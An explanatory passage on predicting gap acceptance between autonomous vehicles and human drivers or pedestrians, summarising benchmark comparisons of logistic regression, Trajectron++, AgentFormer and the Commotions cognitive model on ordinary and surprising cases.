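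At the other extreme, a pedestrian entered the conflict zone only 0.9 s after an AV had left it, a shorter gap than in 99 per cent of the cases. The pedestrian had walked at a constant speed and passed behind the vehicle. A researcher who labels whoever goes second as yielding would count both the pedestrian and the waiting driver, although the pedestrian made no visible adjustment and the driver may have been waiting for something else. Labels based on a change from unhindered movement would exclude the pedestrian, but the researcher would need a wider view of the scene to tell why the driver waited.

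### How much a forecast loses by using timing alone

A forecast based only on arrival times leaves out glances, past movement, other road users and the layout of the intersection. If these matter a lot, models that learn from whole recorded paths should clearly outperform simple ones. One simple model, a four-input network by Mertens and colleagues, correctly predicted who would go first in 83.6 per cent of its validation scenarios.

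Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2023), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, compared six models on the same data. Four, of which logistic regression is the simplest, predict only whether a driver will go in front of a vehicle that has priority. The other two, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, are neural networks that predict the driver's whole path. The data came from lane changes on German motorways, entries to German roundabouts and left turns in a driving simulator.

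Each model was tested in two ways. One test used a random fifth of the cases, held back from training. The other held back the fifth in which drivers had behaved most surprisingly, by accepting very short gaps or refusing very long ones, so the training data contained no such behaviour. The main score was the AUC.

Logistic regression had the best AUC in all 16 comparisons on the random cases, but in only 2 of 16 on the surprising cases. AgentFormer has ten times as many parameters as Trajectron++ but consistently did worse, and Schumann and colleagues suspect that the datasets were too small for it.

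For an AV, wrongly expecting a driver to wait is far more dangerous than braking unnecessarily. Schumann and colleagues therefore also set each model's threshold low enough that it never missed a driver who went, then counted how many of the waiting drivers it still classified correctly. They used predictions made at the last moment when the AV could still brake safely. On the surprising cases, no model did much better than random guessing on both of the datasets that allowed this test. An AV that relied on any of these models to catch every driver who goes in such cases would have to brake for almost everyone.

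Timing is also a weak guide for stationary cars, as the left turns show. The turning car starts from a standstill, and this dataset was usually the hardest to predict when the models were given only two moments of the car's path. With ten moments it was much easier, partly because the prediction came later, when some drivers had already decided and begun to move.

A second benchmark comes closer to testing timing alone. In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) gave every model only the two vehicles' positions at two moments, enough to work out their speeds. They tested a psychological model called Commotions, in which a simulated driver perceives the other vehicle imprecisely, weighs the value of going first or second, and changes speed only after enough evidence has built up. The data covered left turns,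 roundabouts and a simulated right-angle crossing. The table shows how often Commotions was clearly better or worse at predicting who goes first.

| Commotions compared with | Random cases | Surprising cases |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (8 comparisons) | Better in 1, worse in 2 | Better in 6, worse in 0 |
| Trajectron++ (8 comparisons) | Better in 1, worse in 2 | Better in 0, worse in 2 |

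On ordinary cases, the three models again performed similarly. On surprising ones, the psychological assumptions in Commotions seem to have helped it make smaller errors than logistic regression, though each of these comparisons rests on a single division of the data. Trajectron++ did at least as well, but it received the vehicles' positions in two dimensions, while Commotions received only the distance along each path. Logistic regression improved in three of eight random comparisons in the left-turn and roundabout data when it received both dimensions, so a car's sideways position carries some information that arrival times leave out.

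The version of Commotions that did best in these tests assumed the vehicle with priority would keep its speed. Letting both vehicles react to each other made little difference on random cases and hurt more often than it helped on surprising ones. In most of these encounters the driver with priority had little reason to react, so this result doesn't mean drivers ignore each other.

For ordinary encounters, distance and speed contain most of the information these models could use, and a more complicated model gained little. The benchmarks don't show how much is lost by reducing distance and speed to a single time offset, because even logistic regression used the positions as inputs. The loss is probably noticeable, because people judge a fast, distant car differently from a slow, near one with the same arrival time.

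Trajectron++ (2020) and AgentFormer (2021) learned from small datasets. Current predictors learn from far larger ones and may well do better on ordinary traffic. Average accuracy would not show whether they also do better on the shortest gaps that drivers accept, because such gaps are too rare to affect the average.
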